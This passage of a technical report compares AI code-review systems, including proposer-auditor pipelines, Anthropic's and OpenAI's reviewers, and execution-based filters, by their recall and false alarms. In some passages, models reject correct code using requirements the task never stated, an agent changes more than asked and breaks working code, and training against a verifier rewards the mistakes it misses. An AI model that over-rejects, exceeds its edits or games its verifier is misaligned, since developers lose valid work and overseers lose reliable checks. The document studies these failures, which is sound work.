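| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| One reviewer, without nitpicks and unreal problems | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| One reviewer, five most serious comments | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
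| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The system found 14 of the 45 faults without the validator and nine with it. With one reviewer instead of three, the validated list contained five of the faults. The extra reviewers thus made up for some of the faults the validator deleted.

The drop in the false alarm rate overstates how much the validator improved the reviews. The rate is an average over merge requests, and the published figures are consistent only if a merge request without comments counts as having no false alarms. On that basis, the validator raised the number of merge requests without comments from one to six, which accounts for about 11 of the 12 percentage points by which the rate fell. Every merge request in the test contained a serious fault, so a review without comments was always a miss. The rate is also too high at every stage, because it counts comments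 about other real problems as false alarms.

The validator deleted more faults with some models than with others. With Mistral Large in every role, it deleted none of the 12 faults found and lowered the false alarm rate from 91% to 87%. With Qwen2-72B, it deleted six of 18 faults and hardly changed the false alarm rate. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it deleted eight of nine faults.

Lu and colleagues also mixed the two Llama models. When the smaller one reviewed and the larger one validated, the system found eight faults, almost as many as with the larger model in both roles, and its false alarm rate was 56%. With the roles reversed, it found only one fault. They conclude that the validator matters more because it is closer to the final decision. The test is small, but it shows that a weak validator can waste a strong reviewer's work.

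### What a wider search costs

Adding reviewers raised recall at Kuaishou but also produced more false alarms. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* gives figures for this trade-off. Kodus sells AI code review and was testing its own product, using 136 known bugs from five code repositories.

| Search | Known bugs found | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
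| Ordinary | 72 | 170 | 30% | 53% |
| Several runs, merged | 84 | 328 | 20% | 62% |
| Difference | 12 | 158 | 7% | – |

Only 7% of the additional findings were correct. Some of the others may be real bugs that nobody had labelled. This problem is common enough that *PROBE* (2026), another test of bug-finding agents, checks unmatched findings separately. The gain of 12 bugs is also only twice the difference Kodus saw between repeated runs, which was about six bugs.

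A developer who had to read 170 more findings to find 12 more bugs would probably stop reading. An auditor makes the wider search worthwhile only if the final list is better than the ordinary one. To keep at least 72 bugs and at most 170 false findings, the auditor would have to keep 86% of the real bugs and let through at most 52% of the false findings.

Kodus tried an auditor in which several verifiers voted on each finding. In one run, it kept 52 of 83 real bugs (63%) and 159 of 294 false findings (54%), which is not much better than deleting findings at random. If Kodus counted the results of the audited search and the ordinary search at the same stage, the ordinary search without voting was clearly better, with 20 more real bugs and 11 more false findings.

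Other auditors do better, but they also delete many real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports on two systems that filtered warnings from a program that scans code for errors, with a language model making the final decision. BugLens removed 127 of 160 false alarms and 14 of 40 confirmed bugs, and the coding agent Codex removed 124 of the false alarms and 18 of the bugs. The next table applies the rates of several auditors to Kodus's 170 additional findings. The results are only illustrative because these auditors worked on different material.

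| Auditor | Real items kept | False items passed | Of 12 extra bugs, left | Of 158 extra false findings, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodus, voting | 63% | 54% | 8 | 85 |
| Codex | 55% | 23% | 7 | 36 |
| BugLens | 65% | 21% | 8 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Meta, with rules | 37% | 15% | 4 | 24 |
| Trained validator at Meta, with rules | 13% | 0.6% | 2 | 1 |

Meta's trained validator is the only one that leaves more real bugs than false findings, but it also deletes ten of the 12 real bugs that the wider search was meant to add. Even the good auditor from the earlier example, which keeps 90% of true items and passes 15% of false ones, would leave 11 real bugs and 24 false findings. When so few of the additional findings are correct, they are worth reading only if the auditor is very accurate both at keeping real bugs and at removing false findings.

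Searching harder in a single run did not help either. Telling Gemini Flash to inspect more of each change raised the share of known bugs among the candidates from 37% to 53%, but the number that reached developers fell from 34 to 31. The cost per change rose from about $0.29 to $0.45.

Kodus traced its missed bugs through the pipeline and found that they were lost at different stages. The verifier had deleted some correct findings only because it could not confirm them. Requiring a concrete reason for each deletion roughly doubled the share of known bugs that reached developers. In another test, 11 correct findings passed the verifier but were lost because the software could not attach them to a changed line. A team that looked only at the final comments would have blamed the proposer for all of these misses.

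The largest group of misses, however, never reached the verifier. In one case, the model read a line of Ruby that passed a user-supplied URL to `Kernel#open`. It discussed security risks nearby but missed that this function can make a network request, so it never reported that an attacker could choose the request's destination.

### One pass and two at equal cost

A second pass uses more computation, and a single pass given the same amount might do just as well. Only a comparison using the same amount of computation can show whether splitting the work itself helps. Such comparisons are rare, and the tests at Meta, Kuaishou and Kodus did not include one.

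Two studies of code review compare simple and elaborate designs that use different amounts of computation, and their results conflict. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) tested a system in which 18 agents each look for one kind of problem and check their own comments, before another model filters and combines the results. The system used about 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per code change, while a single prompt that merged the 18 sets of instructions used about 1,600. A language-model judge rated 56% of the single prompt's reviews as accurate, compared with 49% for the 18-agent system.

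This shows that a thirtyfold budget can fail to improve the results, but the study did not measure recall, which 18 specialists might have improved. In a second comparison, between agents with access to tools, the judge rated 75% of the multi-agent group's reviews as accurate and 64% of the single agent's. The group used almost ten times as many tokens as the single agent.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured recall, the share of known defects that a review finds, on 174 defects in open-source Python code. It compared a single review with one that the same model repeatedly criticised and revised. Revision raised recall for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and the judge, and also raised the share of comments that were useful. In the first version of *CR-Bench* (2026), the same technique raised recall but added noise. Neither result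 shows what a single pass would have found with the same extra computation.

Even with revision, the best systems in CR-Bench-v2 found only about a third of the defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent caught 71.9% of the bugs in another collection, and performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's own code. Recall figures from different sets of bugs are therefore not comparable, which makes a controlled comparison on one set necessary.

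The most careful comparison of this kind comes from outside code review. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, had 12 open-weight models answer questions and write programs. In 48 pairs of models, each model reviewed the other's answer and wrote the final one. Review beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of 96 cases, and it cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much. Reviewers often gave up their own correct answers after reading a wrong one. Letting both models answer independently and using a small statistical model to choose between their answers was cheaper than review and 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate.

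These tasks each called for a single answer, whereas a code review can include findings from both models. The result still suggests that letting a second pass rewrite the first one's work is risky, and it supports having two proposers search independently before anyone compares their lists. The models were fairly small and mostly answered without extended reasoning, so stronger reviewers may be harder to mislead.

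Tests of coding agents are more favourable to a separate reviewer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that independent review raised the share of tasks solved by up to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 6.6 on another. Extra checks by the agent itself raised it by up to 6.0 and 6.2 points, and cost more. On the second benchmark, review and the resulting revisions added at most 4% to the cost of running the agent alone, so extra computation can hardly explain the gain.

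*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared a single verifier with several coordinated ones, using nearly the same number of tokens, in a pipeline that checks and repairs artificial websites used to train agents. The share of feasible tasks was 70.4% with the single verifier and 87.4% with the coordinated ones. But the coordinated verifiers also directed the repairs, so the gain does not come from splitting the checks alone.

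When the task is to list bugs, a fair baseline for a proposer and an auditor would be a single proposer that runs several times on the same total budget and keeps only the findings that recur. Kodus considered counting recurrences, but its merged lists did not record which run produced each finding.

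## Code review in use at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to review nearly all of their own code changes. At Anthropic, some agents look for bugs and others check their reports, while OpenAI trained a single reviewer to do both jobs. Most of the companies' published figures come from daily use, so they cover the comments developers received better than the bugs the AI missed.

### Bug hunters and verifiers at Anthropic

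Anthropic released its system, Code Review, in March 2026. It starts work when a developer opens a pull request, another name for a merge request. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes three stages:

1. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security vulnerabilities or mishandled edge cases.
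2. A verification step checks each candidate against what the code actually does and removes false positives.
3. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the lines concerned.

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several verifiers vote on each finding from the bug hunters (Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). The bug hunters are the proposers and the verifiers are the auditors. Giving each hunter its own class of problem should reduce overlap between their searches.

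A team can adjust both passes with a file named `REVIEW.md`, which the system adds to every agent's instructions. The online shop could write there that every discount code needs an expiry check, which would prompt the hunters to look for one. The file can also cause omissions. If the team uses it to tell the agents to ignore a folder of generated code, neither the hunters nor the verifiers will report a bug there. Other rules make the audit stricter, for instance by requiring agents to cite a file and line for any claim about the code's behaviour instead of relying on a function's name.

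Developers who run a review on their own machine can choose how much it reports. Low and medium effort show only high-confidence findings. Higher settings cover more and include findings that are less certain.

A review on Anthropic's servers takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, depending partly on how many issues need verification. A wider search therefore raises the cost of both finding issues and verifying them. InfoQ (2026) reported that early commenters questioned whether teams with many changes could spare the time and money.

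In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* presented an agent that can approve routine changes without a person if the team's written policy allows it. This made missed bugs more consequential, because the policy can take Code Review's findings into account, and a review without findings may count in favour of merging.

### What the published figures measure

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive review comments before the company used the system, and 54% did by March 2026. These percentages don't measure how many of the comments are correct or how many bugs they miss.

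The same announcement says that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests few false reports, but how strongly depends on how many findings the engineers rated. If they rated only one in ten, up to a tenth of the rated findings could have been wrong. A busy engineer may also ignore a false report without marking it. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of false findings than to an estimate of it.

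Anthropic also reports results by pull request size. Reviews found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, with an average of 0.5. Large changes thus averaged fewer than 0.75 findings per 100 lines, and small ones averaged more than one. The reviewer may miss more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine lines with little to find. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of the actual bugs.

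The third figure concerns *escaped defects*, bugs that get past every check before the merge. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%.

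Only part of that improvement can be credited to Code Review. Changes also go through automated tests, a separate security review and a second round of tests just before the merge. A classifier determines whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Claude may also have written better code by September, or agents may have submitted smaller changes, each less likely to cause a problem. The team can also respond to a bug by switching off the new feature or adding a fix, neither of which counts as a revert.

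None of these figures measures recall. Comments and ratings cover only what the reviewer reported. Reverts reflect some of what the reviewer missed, but their number also depends on how many bugs the code contained.

### Old incidents and endless rounds

According to the developer paddo in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case, which gives it a source of known misses. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the new version scores higher on these cases.

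Each incident, like each of the 45 costly faults in the Kuaishou test, came from a change that certainly contained a serious bug. But bugs that the reviewer caught before the merge never caused incidents, so the cases are largely bugs that earlier checks missed. A reviewer could find only 30% of them and still catch most bugs in ordinary changes. The score is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of the reviewer than to estimating its recall.

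Even that comparison can mislead. A version that reports more of everything will also find more of the old incidents, so the team needs to count false reports on harmless changes too. If the team keeps adjusting the instructions until the reviewer finds the known cases, the score may rise even though the reviewer is no better at finding new ones. Setting aside the most recent incidents and testing on them only at the end would reveal this.

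The team also limits how often a review repeats. Open findings block a merge, so the author, often an agent, fixes the code and the reviewer reads it again. One pull request went through more than 50 such rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another problem, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

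Such loops can last a long time even if the reviewer is fairly good. Each fix may introduce new bugs, and the reviewer can find many more things to report in older code nearby. If every round has a 90% chance of turning up something else to fix, a change needs ten rounds on average, and 73% of changes still have open findings after the third round.

Acting on review comments can also break working code. The AI company Imbue (2026) gave comments from Claude's reviewer to another agent that corrected the code. In several cases, the agent changed more than the comment called for and broke something that had worked. Longer comments that included the reviewer's full reasoning made this more likely. In one test case, the code passed 16 of 17 tests before the review, and the reviewer found only a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Fixing such problems puts working code at risk for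 a modest benefit.

A limit on rounds prevents wasted work but leaves the disputed findings undecided, so someone still has to determine whether the last finding describes a real bug.

### When every reviewer is Claude

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and Claude models also look for the bugs, vote on the findings and do the security review. When Anthropic released the product, one user quoted by InfoQ objected that this "does not even meet minimum safety standard." paddo argues more carefully that votes from one model are not independent, so five copies of Claude share any blind spot that one of them has.

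The objection matters most when the agents hunting for bugs miss the same bugs as the agent that wrote the code, because a bug they don't report is never voted on.

paddo has some evidence from daily work. After Claude reviews a change, a model from OpenAI, xAI or Google reviews it too, and Claude then checks the new findings against the code. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, these other models produced 597 reviews, of which 51 could be matched to a change that Claude had already reviewed.

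| Second-model reviews made after Claude's | Number |
|---|---|
| All matched reviews | 51 |
| At least one bug that Claude confirmed | 45 |
| At least one serious bug | 29 |

The 29 reviews reported 44 serious bugs in about ten changes. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok each found it separately. Another let one user read another user's files through a specially written file path. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong, so the audit after the second search was worthwhile.

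These bugs are serious, but the log can't show that changing models exposed them, because nobody ran a second Claude review on the same 51 occasions. In Song's controlled experiment, a second Claude session also found errors that the first had missed, though fewer than GPT-5.4 did. The first reviews in the log ran at medium effort, and Anthropic's built-in review command reports only its most confident findings at that setting. If paddo used that command, Claude may have noticed some of the bugs and left them out of its report.

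The counts are rough as well:

- Some developers' commits arrived between the two reviews, so part of the code was new to the second reviewer.
- One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug. It went through many rounds, and earlier fixes may have introduced some of the bugs that later rounds found.
- A small model extracted the numbers from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample.
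- The 51 matched reviews are less than a tenth of the 597, and they may not be typical.

paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", which is about right. It shows that a passing review from Claude can leave serious bugs for another reviewer to find. Running Claude again on the same versions of the code, at the same cost as the second model, would show how many of them require a different model.

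The same post has better evidence that a model repeats its errors, although it comes from writing code, not reviewing it. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out one instruction to the user in every run, at effort settings from medium to maximum, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 runs. More attempts by the same model would hardly have helped in these cases. On another task, however, no model from any company succeeded.

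Some of the protection in Anthropic's process does not depend on a second model. A person must approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Tests are an external check, but Claude may write them with the same misunderstanding that caused the bug.

Two Anthropic posts from November 2026 are relevant to that problem. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends *property tests*. A developer states a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance never becomes negative, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. These inputs do not come from the agent that wrote the code, so they lack its particular bias. In the discount example, the rule could be that an expired discount code never lowers the price. Someone still has to think of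 the rule, but the test then does not depend on a model remembering the unusual cases.

Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) explains that developers can name additional review bots whose comments Claude should read. Claude treats each comment as a claim to check against the code. Another company's model can therefore act as an additional proposer with Claude as its auditor, much as in paddo's setup. This could reduce omissions, but Claude may still dismiss a real bug that it fails to understand.

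### OpenAI's single reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex. A single agent searches the code, tests its suspicions and decides what to report, instead of handing a list of possible bugs to separate verifiers. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, in addition to all of OpenAI's own.

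The researchers compared several versions of the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects and had people judge the comments. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it had the whole repository and could run code, it had better evidence, so it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms without a separate auditor. Special training for code review improved the results further.

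OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic's team chose high recall over a lighter review because engineers there take full responsibility for their changes and need a review they can trust.

Trębacz and colleagues express the decision to comment as a balance of expected costs:

Value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

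The cost of checking applies to every comment, since the developer has to read it before knowing whether it is right. The last term covers the further damage from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary edit or lost trust. Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. A comment is worthwhile when pS − V − (1 − p)F is above zero, which means

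p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm costs another 30. The required confidence then depends on how much time a correct comment would save:

| Possible finding | Time saved if correct | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that corrupts customer data | 10 hours | 7% |
| Wrong result in a rarely used report | 1 hour | 50% |
| Unclear variable name | 10 minutes | Never worthwhile |

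A reviewer that uses one confidence threshold for all problems will therefore either leave out possible serious ones or post too many trivial ones. But the formula only works if the reviewer's confidence is realistic.

The right balance between precision and recall differs between projects, so OpenAI lets developers adjust it with written instructions. These can range from asking for only the most critical and certain problems, which favors precision, to asking for as many findings as possible, which favors recall. GPT-5.1-Codex did better on both measures than GPT-5 with repository access and special supporting software, so a better model can improve both at once.

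OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT (2024) made a similar trade-off by sampling many critiques of a piece of code and selecting among them. The selection score included an adjustable bonus for each passage a critique flagged. A larger bonus favoured critiques that missed fewer bugs but reported more that didn't exist. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for everyday use.

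### Different verifiers for training and for developers

OpenAI also uses a verifier to train the models that write code, but with the opposite priorities. During training, the verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it rejects some good programs. Rewarding a wrong program trains the model to repeat the mistake, whereas rejecting a correct one usually loses only one useful example. The verifier can also use extra information about the task, so it does not have to guess what the developer wanted.

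A reviewer for human developers rarely has that information. It has to interpret incomplete requirements and unfamiliar conventions, and each false alarm takes up someone's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train this reviewer separately. They warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy one verifier may write overly cautious or artificial code, which would make later review harder.

Using separate verifiers for training and review may also reduce shared errors. Training against a verifier rewards the mistakes it misses, so those mistakes are likely to survive in the model. A reviewer with the same gaps would miss them too. OpenAI's arrangement offers only limited protection against this, because the reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model with different tasks.

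### Reviewing code from the same model

If using the same model to write and review code causes problems, the reviewer should do worse on code that Codex wrote. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this in developers' reactions. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

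The edit rate is a rough guide to precision. A developer may leave a real but minor problem alone, or accept a mistaken comment because Codex offers to make the change. The difference of seven percentage points could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people are less willing to revise code they did not write. More than 80% of reactions to the same reviewer's comments were positive, which is much higher than the edit rates. That gap is a reason not to compare OpenAI's edit rates with the share of findings that Anthropic's engineers marked incorrect, which was under 1%.

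Trębacz and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the reviewer is about as effective on code from its own model as on other code. But edit rates cover only the comments it made. If it missed twice as many bugs in Codex's code but its comments were right just as often, the edit rate would stay the same.

The researchers' other experiment does measure recall, on a limited set of bugs. They collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, then counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex also found when given different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mostly made its confidence more realistic and reduced false alarms, as an auditor is meant to do.

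The reviewer consistently found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. This is better evidence about omissions than the edit rates, and it suggests the reviewer was less effective on code from its own model.

One explanation is a shared blind spot, and another is that the remaining bugs in a strong model's code are harder to see, as Zhou and colleagues found for nearly every judge they tested. Giving the same reviewer equally strong code from another company's model would help distinguish the two. The test set probably understates any shared blind spot, because it includes only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer noticed. A bug that both the earlier and current reviewers miss would not lower the measured recall.

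## Security reports and code objections tested by running the code

Reviewers that share a blind spot can also agree on a bug that does not exist. False security reports take up time because someone has to investigate each one. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Running the code is an external check that can settle many such reports, but only if someone thinks of the right test.

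### A flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

Agarwal used AI agents to search for flaws in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The first campaign used more than 80 agents, which reported a *padding oracle* in the code that decrypts messages and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10. A padding oracle is a flaw in which a program's different reactions to invalid messages reveal secret information.

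Ten agents, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, reviewed the report and confirmed it. Agarwal writes in the introduction that all 80 agents endorsed the report, including reviewers assigned to refute findings, but mentions only the ten confirmations in the detailed account. Another agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. In the two cases with a wrong key, the library returned identical values. A sender could learn nothing by comparing them, so the reported flaw did not exist.

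All the agents had assumed that correctly formatted padding meant the library had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but from an altered message with correctly formatted padding, the library obtains a wrong key. A later integrity check then fails, and the result looks the same as for bad padding.

Reviewers told to refute a claim look for a weak step, but none of these reviewers saw this step as weak. In Han's model, the report was an error with an α close to 1, which further reviewers of the same kind would nearly always accept. The agent that ran the test may well have held the same assumption, but the library's output did not depend on what the agent assumed.

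The reviewers could have run such a test from the start. Agarwal partly attributes the lapse to habits from a project on the C++ standard, where agents had no program to run and could only reason from the text.

The test refuted one claim about how the library behaves, but its three cases could not rule out a weakness of this type in the decryption code that appears only under other conditions. OpenSSL (2026) disclosed such a weakness in the same part of the library on 9 June, after Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it in April. The project rated it as low severity because it considers an application that meets the necessary conditions very unlikely. Neither Agarwal nor OpenSSL connects the two reports, so the later flaw does not show that the ten reviewers were right.

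### What each stage of Refute-or-Promote removes

The incident happened before Agarwal had a fixed procedure, and it led to the rule that a finding needs a successful test before it goes to a project's maintainers. The later procedure starts with three or more proposers, which each search a different part of the code with different background material and must explain why each finding might be harmless. Four stages of auditing follow.

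| Stage | Reviewers | What they see | Findings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate and two opponents | Opponents see only the claim | About 63% of the original 171 |
| B | Two advocates and three opponents | One opponent sees the whole case so far, one a selected summary, one only the claim | About 42% of those left |
| C | Agents that run tests and reassess severity | The running software | No separate figure |
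| D | At least one model from another family | A short summary and where to start in the code | About 5 |

These figures do not add up. Stages A and B would account for about 134 of the roughly 135 removals Agarwal reports across all four stages, leaving too few for the five in Stage D, let alone any in Stage C. Agarwal explains that some campaigns added new findings partway through, which distorts the combined counts. One person also assigned the removals to stages after the fact. Most findings were evidently removed through argument before anyone ran a test, but the number of false reports that only a test could have stopped is unknown.

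The finished procedure removed 25 of 30 findings in the two projects that used it. A high removal rate does not show that the removed findings were false, as Kwon's warning about code review implies. Acceptance by outside maintainers is better evidence. Agarwal lists 36 outcomes that outsiders have accepted or are considering. More than 20 are defects in written specifications, and about a dozen are security flaws or fixes in software, including four flaws with entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These 36 outcomes are therefore a different set from the security findings that survived, which also number about 36, out of 171.

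One of the four is a real flaw in OpenSSL. Agarwal attributes it to a second campaign, which began on 29 March and required tests, but OpenSSL dates Agarwal's report to 18 March. Unless one of the dates is wrong, the flaw cannot count as a success of the test requirement.

Agarwal states that the procedure does not measure recall, so the number of flaws it misses is unknown, and describes one flaw that it nearly lost. Reviewers unanimously rejected a finding in lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices, because they believed only an implausibly large 174 MB file could trigger it. An agent with a different task then found that 4.8 KB was enough, and the flaw received a public entry. The procedure has no stage that reconsiders rejected findings, so a wrong rejection stands unless a person overturns it.

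The proposers also missed flaws. OpenSSL's June advisory lists 18 flaws and credits one to Agarwal, which shows that many flaws can remain in a library after a search whose surviving reports are mostly sound. The search's recall can't be taken as 1 in 18, though, because the other flaws were found by many researchers over several months and Agarwal was aiming for precision rather than coverage.

### A filter that runs the reviewer's own fix

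In the OpenSSL case, an agent had to design a test for the claim. Testing is easier when the reviewer supplies corrected code, because a program can run the original and the correction side by side. Jin and Chen (2026) built a filter based on this comparison after finding that language models often reject correct code (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*).

The study used more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task has a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged the programs without running them. Asking for an explanation and a fix made some models much stricter. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair the code.

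The models gave 4,190 reasons for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement the task did not contain.

Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a faulty program that the model accepts, and their false negative is a correct program that it rejects. In most writing on code review, a false positive is a report of a bug that does not exist. The terms *false acceptance* and *false rejection* avoid the confusion.

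When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement.

| Original program | Reviewer's fix | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Dropped, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Dropped |
| Fails | Passes | Stands |
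| Fails | Fails | The model judges again, at most twice, and the objection stands if nothing changes |

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example of a valid objection. Claude Haiku rejected a greatest-common-divisor function because it kept calling itself with the same values when given 35 and 21. The corrected function returned 7 and passed the tests.

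The next table shows Jin and Chen's error rates (in percent) for the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix, before and after the filter.

| Model | HumanEval, correct code rejected | HumanEval, faulty code accepted | MBPP, correct code rejected | MBPP, faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 → 23.2 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 88.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 → 5.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 30.1 → 10.2 | 11.1 → 10.2 |
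| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0 → 8.7 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 61.2 → 27.2 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 27.4 | 4.9 → 6.1 | 90.8 → 23.6 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 → 16.5 | 3.7 → 5.5 | 74.1 → 43.5 | 4.3 → 4.7 |

When the filter audited GPT-4o's objections on HumanEval, it kept 98% of the valid ones and let through 33% of the baseless ones. In the code review tests, the auditors that removed as many false reports also deleted a third or more of the real bugs. However, the HumanEval programs were much shorter and came with tests.

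Gemini accepted faulty code less often after filtering, even though the filter examines only rejections and so can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The model probably gave somewhat different answers in the two runs, so small changes elsewhere in the table may also be noise.

The filter can also drop a valid objection, because it tests the reviewer's fix instead of the objection itself. This happens when a reviewer notices a bug but writes a bad fix, and the tests miss the bug but catch the mistake in the fix.

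### The replication and its corrected labels

Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies and found that many of the benchmark's labels were unreliable. The released code for MBPP defined its tests but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 correct programs and 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the correct programs and none of the faulty ones passed.

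Farrag then checked the labels in two steps. In the first, an audit, Farrag ran each program against the strongest public tests available and set aside those whose label did not match the result. In the second, Farrag compared disputed programs with their written requirements, using inputs that might expose a defect, and found faults in 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct.

| Study and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
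|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop between the first two rows comes from newer models and other changes in the set-up, not from better labels. The third row also adds Java programs and counts verdicts slightly differently. The last step shows the effect of the labels most clearly because it uses the same models and the same kinds of programs. Correcting the labels cut the false rejection rate by almost two thirds, since many apparent false alarms were accurate reports of defects missing from the benchmark's labels.

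The rates in the last row may be somewhat too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Some accepted programs that count as correct may also be faulty. Another 29 programs fail only at the numerical limits of the language. If they count as correct, the two rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

Models caught about 99% of the faulty programs with both prompts, so the longer prompt did not improve recall, but it did give developers a fix to check. When a model rightly rejected a faulty program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time, or 85% on the strictest test suites. A low false rejection rate can still produce many false alarms when most submissions are correct. At the corrected rates, about 35% of rejections under the longer prompt would be of correct code if 10 of 100 programs were faulty, and 12% if 30 were.

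### Which evidence overturned the objections

The filter had less to correct in the replication. Under the longer prompt, the six models made 195 rejections of Python programs that had passed the audit as correct, and the filter reversed 62 of them. The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%.

| Result of running both versions | Rejections | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on every generated input | 39 | Reversed |
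| The fix failed the benchmark's tests | 20 | Reversed |
| The fix crashed on a generated input | 3 | Reversed |
| Different outputs on a generated input | 82 | Kept |
| The original crashed or did not finish on a generated input | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

Farrag replaced the hidden tests with the examples printed in each requirement, which a reviewer could also see, and only one of the filter's 1,555 decisions changed. This checked whether the filter relied on answers from the hidden tests, since a benchmark's correct programs normally pass its tests. None of the 62 reversals needed a hidden test. The two sets of tests were identical on MBPP, but most HumanEval tasks have extra hidden tests, and no decision changed there.

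The generated inputs accounted for more of the reversals, 42 in all. GPT-6 Luna had seen one of the benchmark's own example tests when it generated these inputs. When Farrag showed it only the printed examples instead, 18 decisions changed, nine in each direction, so the overall rate stayed the same.

The filter was right to keep so many rejections. In 82 rejections, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs. The requirement allowed the input that produced the difference in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the program's in only two. The inputs were unusual, such as very large whole numbers, negative numbers or text with non-English characters.

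After the final label check, only 58 of the 195 rejections were of programs without a confirmed defect. The filter reversed 30 of these. Its other 32 reversals cleared programs with confirmed defects, although the reviewer may have objected to something else in them. The filter did much better with planted bugs, which mostly show up on ordinary inputs, raising false acceptance only from 0.8% to 1.2%. It thus tends to miss the same defects as the benchmark's tests, those that appear only on inputs nobody tried.

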